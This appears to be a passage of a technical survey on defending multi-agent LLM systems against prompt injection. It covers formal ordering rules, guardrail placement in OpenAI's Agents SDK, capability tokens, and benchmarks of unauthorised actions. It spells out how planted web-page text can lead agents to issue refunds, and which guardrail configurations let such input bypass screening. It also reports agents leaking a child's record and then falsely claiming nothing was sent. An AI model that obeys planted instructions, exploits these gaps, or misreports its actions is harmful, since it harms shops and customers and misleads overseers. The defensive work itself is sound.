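AG(issue_refund ⇒ screen_called)

AG(open_page ⇒ A[¬issue_refund U screen])

AG means "in every state on every path", and A[φ U ψ] means "on every path, φ holds until ψ becomes true". The variable screen_called becomes true at the first screen and stays true, so the upper formula is the ordering rule. Once one screen has run, this formula permits every later refund, whatever the agents read in between. The lower formula forbids a refund between a page and the next screen. The freshness rule needs both formulas, because the customer's message also has to pass a screen.

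The lower formula is slightly too strict. In the standard definition, A[φ U ψ] also requires that ψ does eventually happen. If the research agent opens the delivery page, tells the customer where the parcel is and stops, the run breaks the formula although nobody received any money. A version without this fault is

AG(open_page ⇒ ¬E[¬screen U issue_refund])

where E means "on some path". It states that no path from a page reaches a refund before it reaches a screen, which matches what the automaton checks.

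To test the approach, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a plan for an agent in a security operations centre, where staff respond to alerts about possible attacks. They also wrote seven rules, one of which requires a person to approve before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. For each rule, they altered the plan to break that rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven altered plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which examines one tool call at a time, rejected one. The researchers expected this because they had designed the rules to go beyond what a check on a single call can express. The result shows that the translation from plan to graph works on these cases, but it does not measure how often real plans break such rules.

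Both systems also ran on 97 ordinary tasks, with no planted instructions, from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system. On the other 75, the systems agreed 59 times, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17. Those 17 blocked plans are a drawback of the policies, since nobody was attacking.

The three-state automaton cannot express two of the seven rules. One requires the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. A run that hasn't yet done so still might, so there is no moment at which the automaton could move to error. Both screening rules, by contrast, are safety properties, meaning that a run that breaks one does so at a definite moment and nothing later can repair it. Basin (2012) summarises Schneider's result that a monitor can enforce only safety properties by watching a run, so a runtime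 monitor could in principle enforce the screening rules too.

CaMeLoT has an easier task than a checker for delegation chains, because the complete plan exists before any agent has read untrusted text. It checks one plan for one request, and if the plan fails, it sends the counterexample back to the planning model, which writes a new plan. The support system has no such plan, and its models choose each handoff as they go, partly based on what they have just read, so the graph has to contain every handoff they could choose. Like Agentproof, CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on branches.

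### What Agentproof checks and how fast

Agentproof applies the deletion test and the product construction to graphs that it extracts from four frameworks. Xavier and colleagues say that the algorithms are standard and that a short script could perform some of the checks. They contribute the extraction and a common format. To check an email workflow with eight nodes in the general model checker SPIN, a developer would first have to write about 60 lines in SPIN's own language.

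Agentproof has six structural checks:

- the start connects to every exit
- every node that a run can reach can itself reach an exit
- no node other than an exit is a dead end
- every edge out of a routing node carries the label "conditional"
- the graph contains a human approval step
- every tool node declares its tools

Most of these checks catch ordinary bugs, such as a drafted email that nobody sends. Only the human approval check directly concerns privileged actions, and its default form is weak because any human step in the graph satisfies it. If the shop had a person who reviews complaints, the support system would pass even though no refund reaches that person. An optional variant uses the deletion test. It removes all human nodes and then searches the graph for tools on a sensitive list. Xavier and colleagues prove that if the search finds none of them, every path to those tools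 passes through a human. A developer could run the same test with screening nodes in place of human ones.

The proof depends on correctly identifying the human nodes. For LangGraph, Agentproof looks for the word "human" in a node's name. It would miss a reviewer called `manager_signoff` and raise a false alarm. It could also count `humanize_reply`, a node that makes text sound friendlier, as an approval and then certify a path that no person reviews.

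For rules about order, Agentproof has a small policy language with seven forms, which it compiles into automata.

| Form | What it requires | Automaton states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `G !a` | a never occurs | 2 |
| `a -> F b` | after a, b occurs before a recurs | 3 |
| `a U b` | a holds at every step until b occurs | 3 |
| `a -> F[<=k] b` | after a, b occurs within k steps | k + 2 |
| `a -> F b -> F c` | after a, b and then c occur before a recurs | n + 1 for a chain of n |
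| `(A) AND (B)` | both rules hold | product of the two counts |
| `(A) OR (B)` | at least one rule holds | product of the two counts |

None of these forms can directly express the rule that no refund may happen before a screen. The until form comes closest but accepts only positive terms, so a developer can't write "not `issue_refund` until screen". At run time a developer could work around this by tagging every other event as `not_refund`, but the static mode doesn't have these tags because it derives events from node types and tool names. The limitation is in the policy language, since the product search would accept the three-state automaton.

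Xavier and colleagues wrote one of their own policies, that a deployment requires approval, as `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which requires the approval to come after the deployment. The automaton they define for this form enters its violation state only when a second deployment follows the first with no approval in between, so it does not flag a run that deploys once and never receives approval. The 15 policies they tested all fit the seven forms, but they acknowledge that the same team designed the language and chose the policies. The most natural way to describe an approval requirement is a rule about what must already have happened, and they leave such rules to future work.

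Of the 18 workflows in their benchmark, 5 (27%) had structural defects and 10 (55%) broke a policy requiring human approval. These are not rates for deployed systems. The 27% reflects how many defects the researchers deliberately put in the workflows they wrote. The 55% comes from the default check, which counts workflows that have no human step. The researchers consider some of these findings debatable because a low-risk task may not need human approval. The check also misses workflows whose human step can be bypassed. They plan a larger study of public code on GitHub.

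The speed measurements apply more widely because they depend on a graph's size and shape, not on who wrote it. On synthetic graphs, the structural checks took 4 milliseconds for 1,000 nodes and about 105 milliseconds for 5,000 nodes and 10,713 edges. Above 1,000 nodes, the time grew faster than linearly because two of the checks scan the edges inefficiently. These timings exclude the product search, which explored at most 24 pairs on any of the 18 workflows. The checks are fast enough to run on graphs of this size every time the code changes.

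### The content of the proof

After the repair, the shop has a proof that on every path through the graph, a screening step runs after the last untrusted read and before the refund. The proof treats each screening step as blocking, which means that nothing after it starts until it finishes, and a failed check ends the run. Some frameworks can run a screening step in parallel with the agent it protects, and the graph would then need different edges.

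The proof does not depend on how well the screening works. The checker detects only a node labeled "screen" and an edge leading out of it, so a function that approves every text would satisfy both rules as well as the best available filter. Kim and colleagues note that input guardrails often miss attacks.

A stronger proof requires an assumption about the screen itself. *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives each language-model step a contract stating what must hold before the step and what should hold after it. The contract for a screen might require that any text it lets through contain no planted instructions. The proof then assumes that a step whose preconditions hold can produce a result that meets its contract. A screen that catches most planted sentences may satisfy this assumption and still let one through. Without any such assumption, the shop has proved only that a check ran on every modelled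 path to `issue_refund`, not that the check made the right decision.

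## When agent frameworks run their guardrails

The repaired support system has a second screen on the handoff from research to refund. In OpenAI's library, the Agents SDK, a developer might write that screen next to the agent it should protect:

```python
refund = Agent(name="Refund", tools=[issue_refund],
               input_guardrails=[screen])
research = Agent(name="Research", tools=[read_order, open_page],
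                 handoffs=[refund])
triage = Agent(name="Triage", handoffs=[research, refund],
               input_guardrails=[screen])
```

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, so when a run starts at the triage agent, the refund agent's input guardrails never run. An extractor that finds `input_guardrails` on the refund agent might still draw a screening node in front of it. The graph would then satisfy the freshness rule even though the program violates it.

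### What each guardrail covers

The SDK has input and output guardrails, which a developer attaches to agents, and tool guardrails, which a developer attaches to tools.

| Guardrail | When the library runs it | What it can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | on the user's input, for the first agent only | the run, if the check finishes in time |
| Output | on the final answer, for the agent that produces it | the reply to the customer |
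| Tool | before or after each call of the function tool it is attached to | that call, or the use of its result |

An output guardrail can't stop a refund, because `issue_refund` has already run by the time the refund agent writes its answer. It can block a reply that contains another customer's address, but it can't hold back an address that the research agent has already put in a URL.

A tool guardrail on `issue_refund` runs before every call to that function, whichever agent makes it. The guardrail can allow the call, end the run with an exception, or reject the call with a message. After a rejection, the run continues and the refund agent may try again with a smaller amount, so the graph needs an edge from the guardrail back to the agent.

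Tool guardrails don't cover every call an agent makes. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's guide, *ガードレール*, explains that they don't apply to handoff calls, because the library runs handoffs through different code from ordinary tool calls. They also don't apply to tools hosted by OpenAI or to the built-in tools that control a computer, run shell commands or patch files. When one agent calls another as a tool, the library has no direct option for adding a tool guardrail to that call.

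These gaps affect both repairs for the parcel case. One repair screens each web page before the research agent reads it. If the shop wrote `open_page` as a function tool, a guardrail that runs after the tool can replace a hostile page with a rejection message. If the shop uses OpenAI's hosted web search instead, it can't use this guardrail.

The other repair is to screen the handoff, which a tool guardrail can't do. One candidate is a handoff input filter, a function that edits the conversation before the next agent receives it. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a filter set for the whole run applies only to handoffs that don't define their own, so an analyst has to check each handoff separately.

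### A screen that runs beside the agent

Input guardrails can run in blocking or parallel mode. In blocking mode, the library waits for the guardrail to finish before it calls the agent's model. In parallel mode, it starts the guardrail and the agent together, which shortens the customer's wait. Parallel mode is the default, but OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time the guardrail rejects the input.

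```
blocking:
message ---> [screening] ---> triage ---> refund ---> issue_refund

parallel:
message -+-> [screening] ---> pass or trip
         |
         +-> triage ---> refund ---> issue_refund
```

The proof that screening dominates `issue_refund` assumed blocking mode. In the parallel graph, deleting the screening node leaves a path from the message to the tool, so the proof fails. The deletion test correctly rejects this graph, but it can be too strict for concurrent branches. If the program waited for the screening result before starting the refund agent, every refund would come after screening, but the graph would still contain a path around the screening node.

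A model that follows both branches together avoids this false alarm. Each state is a pair (v, s), where v is the current position in the agent branch and s is the guardrail's status: running, passed or tripped. The model allows these steps:

(v, s) → (u, s), if the graph has an edge from v to u and s ≠ tripped

(v, running) → (v, passed)

(v, running) → (v, tripped)

To model blocking mode, the analyst changes the condition on the agent's steps from s ≠ tripped to s = passed. In either mode, the ordering rule fails if a search from (start, running) reaches (`issue_refund`, running).

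If the triage agent has the only guardrail and every turn starts with that agent, the support system has seven positions apart from the screening node. Combining each position with the three guardrail statuses (running, passed and tripped) gives 21 pairs. In parallel mode, the search reaches all 21, including (`issue_refund`, running), which breaks the rule. The next step can lead to (`issue_refund`, tripped), where the guardrail rejects the message after the shop has paid the refund. In blocking mode, the search reaches nine pairs, and `issue_refund` appears only with the status passed.

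Ordinary tests could easily miss the bad order. The shortest chain to a refund needs two model calls, one for the triage agent to choose the handoff and one for the refund agent to choose the tool. A screen that makes a single call to a small, fast model would usually finish before the refund starts. The refund would run first only when the screen was unusually slow, for example because its server was overloaded.

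OpenAI's guide describes no point at which the agent must wait for a parallel guardrail, but a particular version of the library may have one, such as at the end of the first agent's turn with the model. The analyst would then remove every step in which the triage agent hands off to another agent while the guardrail is still running, and the search would no longer find an early refund. Removing these steps is safe only if the analyst has confirmed the wait in the installed version's code.

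Screens can also interfere with one another. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, can run several checks, called rails, at once. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* warns that the result can depend on timing when rails rewrite the input, and recommends running those rails sequentially. For example, if one rail removes the customer's home address and the next sends the message to an outside moderation service, running them in that order keeps the address from the service, but running them in parallel may expose it. A graph that merges the two rails into one screening node can't show this leak.

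### Turns that start at the refund agent

Each call to the library's `run` function handles one turn of a conversation. The customer's next message starts a new run, and the application chooses which agent receives it. OpenAI's *Results* suggests storing the last agent that ran and reusing it for the next message, and its *Quickstart* recommends this when a specialist should stay in control.

Suppose only the triage agent has an input guardrail. A customer asks how refunds work, the message passes screening, and the triage agent hands over to the refund agent, which answers. The customer's second message contains an injection. The application starts the new run at the refund agent, which is now the first agent, so the library doesn't run the triage agent's guardrail. Nothing screens the second message before it can cause a payment. A graph whose only starting edge leads to the triage agent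 omits this direct path to the refund agent, although the path follows from the rule about first agents and the advice about last agents.

An input guardrail on the refund agent doesn't run when a task arrives by handoff, but it would run on this second message. In parallel mode, however, only one model call now separates the message from the payment. The shop needs blocking mode here, because waiting for the guardrail at the end of the first agent's turn wouldn't help if that turn included the tool call.

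The developer can also set input guardrails in the run configuration instead of on an agent. OpenAI describes these as applying to the initial user input, so they cover the new message whichever agent receives it.

An input guardrail receives only the input that the application passes to the agent, so it may miss older text. If the application passes the whole conversation each time, the guardrail can check a web page from an earlier turn. But if OpenAI's servers store the conversation, the application sends only the new message, and the model receives the old page from the stored conversation. A guardrail that checks only the new message therefore leaves the run dirty.

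Runs can also resume from a saved state after an interruption or an error, and resuming doesn't trigger input guardrails again. If the guardrail itself crashes, a developer who resumes from the saved state could therefore continue without a completed check. OpenAI's example for that case catches the error, substitutes a fallback guardrail and starts a fresh run with the original input.

A separate guardrails package from OpenAI has a setting that raises an exception when a guardrail fails to execute. If the program can continue after such a failure, the graph needs an edge from the failed check to the agent, and the analyst can't count the failed check as a screen.

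### Approval at the tool

A developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the model calls it, the library records a request and pauses the run. The application approves or rejects the request, then resumes the run. The same pause applies after a handoff and inside an agent that another agent has called as a tool, so requiring approval for `issue_refund` covers both delegation chains and later turns that start at the refund agent.

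The pause does not guarantee that a person looks at the refund. OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to decide, and the short example in its guide prints the name of each waiting tool and immediately approves the call. The example is there to show the mechanics, but an extractor that adds a human reviewer wherever a tool needs approval would certify the example as human-reviewed. To determine whether a person decides, the extractor has to find the code that answers the approval request.

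For security-testing agents, OpenAI advises giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. If the review times out, the program should refuse the action, because approving the refund on a timeout would add an edge that bypasses the reviewer.

### Comparing the placements

The table applies if the shop wrote `issue_refund` as a function tool and a later turn can start at any of the three agents.

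| Placement | Ordering rule | Freshness rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input guardrail on triage, parallel | fails, since the refund can come first | fails |
| Input guardrail on triage, blocking | holds only for turns that start at triage | fails, since a web page can arrive later |
| Blocking screen on every handoff | holds for turns that start at triage or research | holds for the same turns if the screen covers everything the refund agent receives |
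| Tool guardrail on `issue_refund` | holds | the check runs late enough but may examine only the call |
| Approval on `issue_refund` | holds | the review comes late enough but may cover only the call |

Checks at the tool give the strongest guarantee of running before the payment, because every route to the payment passes through them. They may also have the least information about where the request came from. In OpenAI's example of a tool guardrail, the function examines the arguments of the call. In the parcel case, those arguments would be a real order number and a plausible amount, and nothing in them would reveal the planted sentence. The order of events can't determine whether a particular refund is justified, which is a question of per-call authorization.

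By contrast, a screen on the output of `open_page` examines the planted sentence itself but doesn't cover a customer who writes directly to the refund agent. The shop could combine this screen with a blocking input guardrail for the whole run and a check on `issue_refund`. The freshness rule would then hold for new messages and web pages, provided the screens cover any stored text the application reloads.

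### Putting the execution rules into the graph

Before proving anything about order, the analyst should translate the framework's execution rules into nodes and edges. For the Agents SDK, this means:

1. Draw an edge from the start to every agent at which a turn can begin. If the application reuses the last agent, include every agent that can give a final answer.
2. Place an agent's input guardrail only on the edge from the start to that agent. Model it as a concurrent branch unless the code selects blocking mode.
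3. Place tool guardrails only around the function tools they are attached to, and leave handoffs and hosted tools without them.
4. Place an approval before the tool, and inspect the application code to see who or what grants it.
5. Place output guardrails after the final answer.
6. Add the paths that error handlers and resumed runs can take.

These rules expose another gap in the code with guardrails on both triage and refund. Suppose the research agent answers a question about a parcel and the next turn starts with that agent. The research agent has no input guardrail, and the refund agent's guardrail doesn't run after a handoff. The search therefore finds the path start → research → refund → `issue_refund`, which has no screen. Switching both existing guardrails to blocking mode wouldn't close this path, but a blocking guardrail for the whole run would.

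The translation also depends on the library's version. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* records that version 0.6.0 began packing the conversation into a single message at each handoff by default, and that version 0.7.0 turned this off by default. A handoff filter that checked the customer's messages one by one could have missed them in the packed format.

Certain local tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models. Since version 0.8.0, when one of these tools fails, the library can by default return the error to the model instead of ending the run. The graph therefore needs an edge from the failed tool back to the agent, and that edge may carry an outsider's text.

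OpenAI (2026) dates version 0.7.0 to January 2026 and version 0.26.0 to November 2026. A team that upgrades the library should check the execution rules and rerun the proof, even if its own code hasn't changed.

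## Capabilities that narrow at each handoff

Even with every screen in the right place, the refund agent can refund any order on behalf of any agent that hands it a task. Screening rules control when `issue_refund` may run, but the shop also needs a rule about whose authority the payment uses. A capability is an object that an agent must present before a tool will run, and it contains a limit, such as the read-only rule in Surapani and colleagues' invoice example.

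### From operating systems to agents

In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed giving each computation a list of capabilities, on computers that ran several people's programs at once. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified which operations the holder could perform on it. The operating system kept the list, so a program could use an entry but could not write one itself. Many systems instead protect each file with a list of the people who may use it, and check who is running the program that requests access.

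Norm Hardy's 1988 article "The Confused Deputy" describes a compiler that had permission to write in the directory holding a company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file using its own permission. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would have had none for the billing file.

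Mark Miller's 2006 dissertation, *Robust Composition*, develops the same idea for programming languages. In an object-capability language, a reference to an object is the capability to use it. Code can start with a reference, create the object itself, or receive a reference from code that already has one. No global name gives access to the object, so code without a reference cannot use it. A type checker can enforce similar rules on agent-written programs.

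Agents often run as separate services rather than inside one program, so they pass signed tokens instead of references. A token lists what its holder may do. Its digital signature, which only the owner of a secret key can produce, stops matching if anyone alters the list.

### The narrowing rule and its proof

Let scope(i) be the set of operations that agent i's token permits, where an operation is a pair such as (read, orders) or (pay, refunds). The root grant, scope(0), comes from the person or company whose authority the chain uses. Attenuation requires, at every handoff,

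scope(i+1) ⊆ scope(i)

The claim is that scope(n) ⊆ scope(0) for every agent n in the chain, however long the chain is. The proof is by induction.

1. For n = 0 the claim is scope(0) ⊆ scope(0), which is true of any set.
2. Suppose scope(n) ⊆ scope(0). The rule gives scope(n+1) ⊆ scope(n), so every operation in scope(n+1) is also in scope(n), and therefore in scope(0). The claim holds for n + 1.

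The same argument can start at any agent k, so scope(n) ⊆ scope(k) whenever k comes before n. An agent's scope therefore never exceeds that of any agent before it. The argument does not depend on how a language model behaves, so the result holds whichever subset a hostile web page leads an agent to pass on.

So far this is a statement about tokens. It becomes a statement about payments only under some assumptions:

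- No agent can forge a token or alter one without detection.
- Every call goes through a check that compares it with the caller's token.
- No agent holds any other credential that the tool would accept.
- The tool and the token agree on what an operation means. If the shop's "read orders" service also lets callers edit an order, a read token permits edits.

### The rule in the support system

Suppose the shop gives the triage agent the rights to read orders, open web pages and pay refunds. The triage agent then passes different subsets of these rights to other agents.

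| Chain | Rights the next agent receives | Can the refund agent pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| triage → refund | refund: pay refunds | yes |
| triage → research → refund | research: read orders, open pages; refund: read orders | no |

In the parcel case, the planted sentence can still lead the research agent to hand off the task. But the research agent has no right to pay, so it cannot pass that right on, and a check at `issue_refund` rejects the call. The refund agent differs between the two chains only in its token; its model, prompt and tool list are the same.

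The rule can block a legitimate refund. If the research agent has to look up the order first and then hands the task to the refund agent, the refund agent won't have the right to issue the payment. The triage agent could pass that right through the research agent, but then an agent that reads strangers' web pages would hold a payment token. The shop could instead have the research agent report back to the triage agent, which then delegates directly to the refund agent.

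The proof limits which rights the triage agent can pass on, but it doesn't determine which ones the agent will pass on. If the agent's model selects them, it could give the research agent the right to pay, and every token in the resulting chain would be valid. To guarantee before deployment that this can't happen, a developer has to fix in code which rights each handoff may carry. A checker can then start from every agent that receives the right to pay from the shop and follow only the handoffs that may carry that right. Here the search starts at the triage agent and reaches the refund agent but not the research agent, so no payment token ever passes through the research agent.

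Each token must also work only for the task it was issued for. If the refund agent still holds a payment token from an earlier direct handoff, it could use that token for the research agent's request.

### A credential outside the chain

Now suppose `issue_refund` reads the shop's payment key from a settings file, as such functions often do. The refund agent can then issue whatever refund the handoff requests. Every token in the chain still follows the narrowing rule, but the payment service doesn't check those tokens, so the refund agent can again act as a confused deputy. Because the refund agent has this standing credential, the static search has to treat it as another starting point.

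In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) looked for built-in limits on delegated authority in four common frameworks and standards. They found none in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules tie a token to one server but don't narrow it from one agent to the next. They ran an attack scenario only on LangGraph, and relied on inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and reading the protocol's specification. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, but their finding about the three frameworks is easy to believe because none is presented as an authorization system.

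They also simulated a compromised agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When each agent passed on a broad credential unchanged, the compromised agent could perform all 8,100. With narrowed tokens, it could perform an average of 1.5 across 2,000 random scenarios. The size of this gap depends on how large the researchers made the environment and how small they made the tasks. In real systems too, the number of actions a compromised agent can perform would depend on the task with narrowed tokens and on the whole environment with a broad credential.

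### Verifying a token chain

AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) implements the rule for calls made through the Model Context Protocol. A policy engine issues the root token, and a gateway in front of the tools checks every call. Neither component contains a language model.

A root token contains an agent, an action, a resource, a declared purpose, a session, an expiry time and a budget of calls, among other fields. When the agent delegates, the new token also identifies both agents, the parent token and the number of further handoffs allowed. Writing a for the action, r for the resource, b for the budget, e for the expiry time and d for the remaining depth, a child token (marked ′) must satisfy

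a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

A handoff must copy the action and resource exactly, which is stricter than the subset rule. An agent can narrow its successor's rights by withholding a token or by reducing the token's lifetime or budget. It can't turn a token for all refunds into a token for one order, so the policy engine has to issue the narrow token at the start.

For a refund that goes directly from triage, the tokens might look like this:

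| Field | Root token, held by triage | Child token, held by refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action and resource | pay, refunds | pay, refunds |
| Budget | 1 call | 1 call |
| Expiry | 12:00:30 | 12:00:20 |
| Further handoffs | 2 | 1 |

When the refund agent calls `issue_refund`, the gateway works backwards from the newest token.

1. It checks the delegating agent's signature on the child token. The signature covers every other field.
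2. It compares the child's limits with a copy of the parent's limits from the moment of delegation. A longer lifetime or a larger budget fails here.
3. It checks whether anyone has revoked this token.
4. It moves to the parent and repeats these steps until it reaches the root.
5. It checks the root token for revocation and verifies its signature with the policy engine's key.

The gateway also checks that the calling agent is the one named in the token, that the token has not expired or used up its budget, and that the token's action and resource match the call. It repeats these checks on every call instead of reusing an earlier approval, so if the shop revokes triage's token, the refund agent's next call fails even though nobody revoked the refund agent's own token.

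The strict inequality on depth limits a chain starting with d = 2 to at most two handoffs. The inequality on budgets compares each child only with its parent, so it doesn't limit the combined budget of siblings. A parent with a budget of one call could create two children with one call each, and both would satisfy the relation. To limit the shop to a single payment, the gateway would have to count all of these calls with one shared counter.

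Binding a token to an agent protects against theft only as well as the system identifies its agents. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, which checks tokens in a similar way, rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens in a test. But when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, a stolen token worked.

In AgentCap, an agent can also request a fresh root token from the policy engine. If the shop's policy lets the refund agent obtain a payment token this way, that token starts a new chain, so the limits on the research agent's permissions do not apply to it. The policy engine then has the same effect as the payment key in the settings file, except that it first checks its own conditions, including whether the declared purpose is on a permitted list and whether protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, come from a trusted source.

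In tests by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds. AgentCap also reduced the success rate of the attacks in AgentDojo from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. AgentDojo tests one agent at a time, so these results provide evidence for the policy engine's conditions on each call but little evidence about whether narrowing works.

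Before deployment, AgentCap's analyser reads the policy and works out which capabilities one session can hold together. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it classified all 28 pairs and found six that the policy forbids. No permitted combination gave a session both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. The analyser also found that no agent could obtain `delete_customer`, because one rule required a capability that another rule excluded. The analysis covers only which tokens agents hold, so two agents in different sessions might still pass a customer's address between them in ordinary messages.

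### Model checking the rule, and guessing at intent

In SentinelAgent, a design for American government agencies, a single service signs every token. When an agent asks to delegate, the service signs only if the requested scope is a subset of the agent's own. Obligations can only be added, so every later token must include any security controls the root grant requires. An instruction such as "read only" would then stay attached to the invoice task through each handoff.

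Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, wrote the design in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and transitions. The accompanying model checker explored every reachable state of two configurations, with 368,509 and 2,744,789 states. It tested six invariants, statements that must be true in every state:

- authority only narrows
- the original security controls stay in force
- an auditor can trace each action back to the root
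- a detected violation can spread only so far
- agents make only the API calls that their scope lists
- agents return only the types of output that their scope lists

The model checker found no violations. It covers only configurations of the sizes Patil chose, whereas the induction proof covers chains of any length. But the model checker also covers how issuing, using and revoking tokens interact, which the proof leaves out. Both apply to the design rather than the working service, which is about 350 lines of Python. A mistake in the service's subset test would break the guarantee without changing the TLA+ result.

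The model checker cannot test a seventh property, which requires each subtask to serve the user's original goal. In one of Patil's examples, the subtask "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could describe community support or the sale of personal data to insurers. To check intent, SentinelAgent looks for suspicious keywords and then uses a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The off-the-shelf model caught 1.7% of malicious delegations. After training on 190 government examples, it caught 88.3%, but the intent check caught only 13% of carefully paraphrased attacks.

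The whole system blocked all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark and none of the 366 harmless cases. The checks on API calls and output types achieved the same result without the intent check, so the benchmark provides no evidence that judging intent adds protection. Patil designed both the system and the benchmark, and built each category of attack so that at least one of the checks could catch it. An attacker who makes a permitted call, returns a permitted type of output and words the request innocently would get through.

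A token's scope is a list of names, and a second list maps each name to API calls. Patil warns that an entry in the second list with a wildcard, such as every address under `/api/records/`, may allow more than intended. Shortening the list of names at each handoff doesn't correct an entry that is too broad.

### Tracing each permission to a human

A company that already has rules about which employees may open which folders may not want to rewrite them for agents. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) starts from such rules, stored as a graph of relations like "Alice may view this folder". It adds agents, delegations and working sessions to the graph without changing any human's permissions.

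Their soundness theorem concerns any agent a that the combined policy allows to perform operation r on object o. For each such case there is a human u such that

1. the original policy allows u to perform r on o,
2. a chain of currently valid delegations leads from u to a, and
3. a has an active session in a scope that covers o.

The proof depends on how the method builds the new permission, which is the original permission plus every agent that both has a session in the right scope and can be reached by delegation from a permitted human. The original policy has no agent type, so any agent with the new permission must meet both conditions. An induction over nested folders covers inherited permissions.

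The theorem assumes that, in the existing policy, delegation starts with humans who have the permission, and that if agents inherit access from a parent folder, humans do too. A corollary is that once someone revokes a delegation, the agent loses the permission unless another human, chain and session still support it.

This guarantee differs from attenuation. The theorem uses the same delegation edges for every operation unless the designer attaches conditions to them. If a manager who may issue refunds delegates to triage, and triage delegates to research, research satisfies the first two requirements for a refund, and only its session's scope can prevent it from issuing one. Ibrahim and Li leave the policy's designer to define which scopes are narrower than others.

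The theorem also guarantees only that some human has the required permission, even if the agent is working on someone else's task. Suppose a manager is allowed to issue refunds, a trainee is not, and both delegate to the same refund agent. When the agent works on the trainee's task, the manager's permission can satisfy the theorem. To prevent this, the shop would have to tie each session to the person who started it.

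Ibrahim and Li timed the checks on synthetic data. With about 786,000 stored relations, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, compared with about 5 without the agents. The mean more than doubled because a minority of checks took much longer.

### Whether limits survive real handoffs

These theorems assume that software passes the limit from agent to agent. In most current systems, the limit reaches the next agent only if a language model repeats it when restating the task. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the limit is lost when nobody is attacking.

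Their benchmark has 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and customer support. Each task combines required work with actions that the user has reserved. For example, the user asks for a batch of supplier payments to review, and the agents have one tool that drafts the batch and another that pays it. The researchers ran every task once with each of six model configurations in a single agent, four peer networks and four hierarchies in which supervisors direct workers.

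| Arrangement, no defence | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 0.4% | about 85% |
| Peer networks | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Hierarchies | 11.7% | 97.1% |

Across the five configurations in which all agents used the same model, the average rate of unauthorised actions was 2.7% with one level of supervision and 19.8% with three. Deeper hierarchies also made many more tool calls. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a three-level hierarchy made about 90 calls per task and a single agent about 7, so part of the increase in unauthorised actions may come from having more chances to go wrong.

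The user's limit weakened or vanished in 3,950 runs, and in 88.2% of them this happened at the first handoff. In one run where it happened later, the user wanted a child's immunisation record ready for a nurse to review before it went to a school. The top supervisor passed on this condition, but the supervisor below forwarded an empty message to two workers, and both sent the record. The final answer incorrectly stated that nothing had been sent.

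Putting a stronger model in charge did not solve the problem. When GPT-5.6 Sol led hierarchies of GPT-5.4 Nano workers, 24.9% of tasks had an unauthorised action, compared with 1.0% when Sol filled every position. Sol's restatements omitted the limit about as often in both cases, but Sol workers, unlike Nano workers, mostly stayed within it anyway.

Xu and colleagues then compared two defences. In both, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools and writes a policy with one rule per tool. Each rule specifies what the tool may be used on and whether the request allows it now, after approval or never. The central version stores this policy outside the agents and checks every tool call against it. The chain version attaches the policy to each handoff. Another language model may then narrow it for the next agent, and ordinary code discards any attempt to widen it.

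| Model configuration | Unauthorised actions: no defence / central / chain | Change in completion: central / chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% / 5.1% / 0.0% | +0.7 / −6.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% / 3.1% / 0.0% | −1.9 / −29.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% / 2.0% / 0.0% | +1.1 / −5.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% / 5.2% / 0.2% | −4.1 / −11.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | −1.2 / −8.0 points |
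| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% / 2.0% / 0.0% | −4.5 / −36.3 points |

The chain version behaved as the induction proof guarantees, and almost no reserved actions took place, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required. The narrowing rule limits the rights an agent can pass on but doesn't require it to pass on any, so even an empty scope satisfies the rule. A delegating model can't foresee every tool that later agents will need, and any right it omits is unavailable for the rest of the chain.

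The table understates the safety of the central version because the experiment had no live user, and the software automatically approved every call that needed confirmation under the policy. When the researchers rescored the same runs with every confirmation refused, unauthorised actions fell to 0.1% or less. Completion fell further, by at most 1.1 points in five configurations and by 5.8 points for Sol.

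This comparison covers only one way of narrowing, in which models decide what to remove from the policy at each handoff. If every agent in the chain version copied the policy unchanged, the checks would give the same verdicts as in the central version, so the lost work comes from what the models removed. A developer with three agents can instead decide in advance what each handoff carries. The central version also has a weakness, because its policy doesn't distinguish between agents. Once a customer's request allows a refund, the research agent may issue it too, if it has the tool.

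In the support system, the customer does not own the shop's money, whereas the user in MasDrift owns the authority that the agents use. A policy compiled from the customer's message alone would let the customer set the root grant, so the shop has to set that grant itself and use the message only to narrow it. Even then, the refund agent could use a valid payment token on the wrong order.

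## Why access to a tool does not authorise every call

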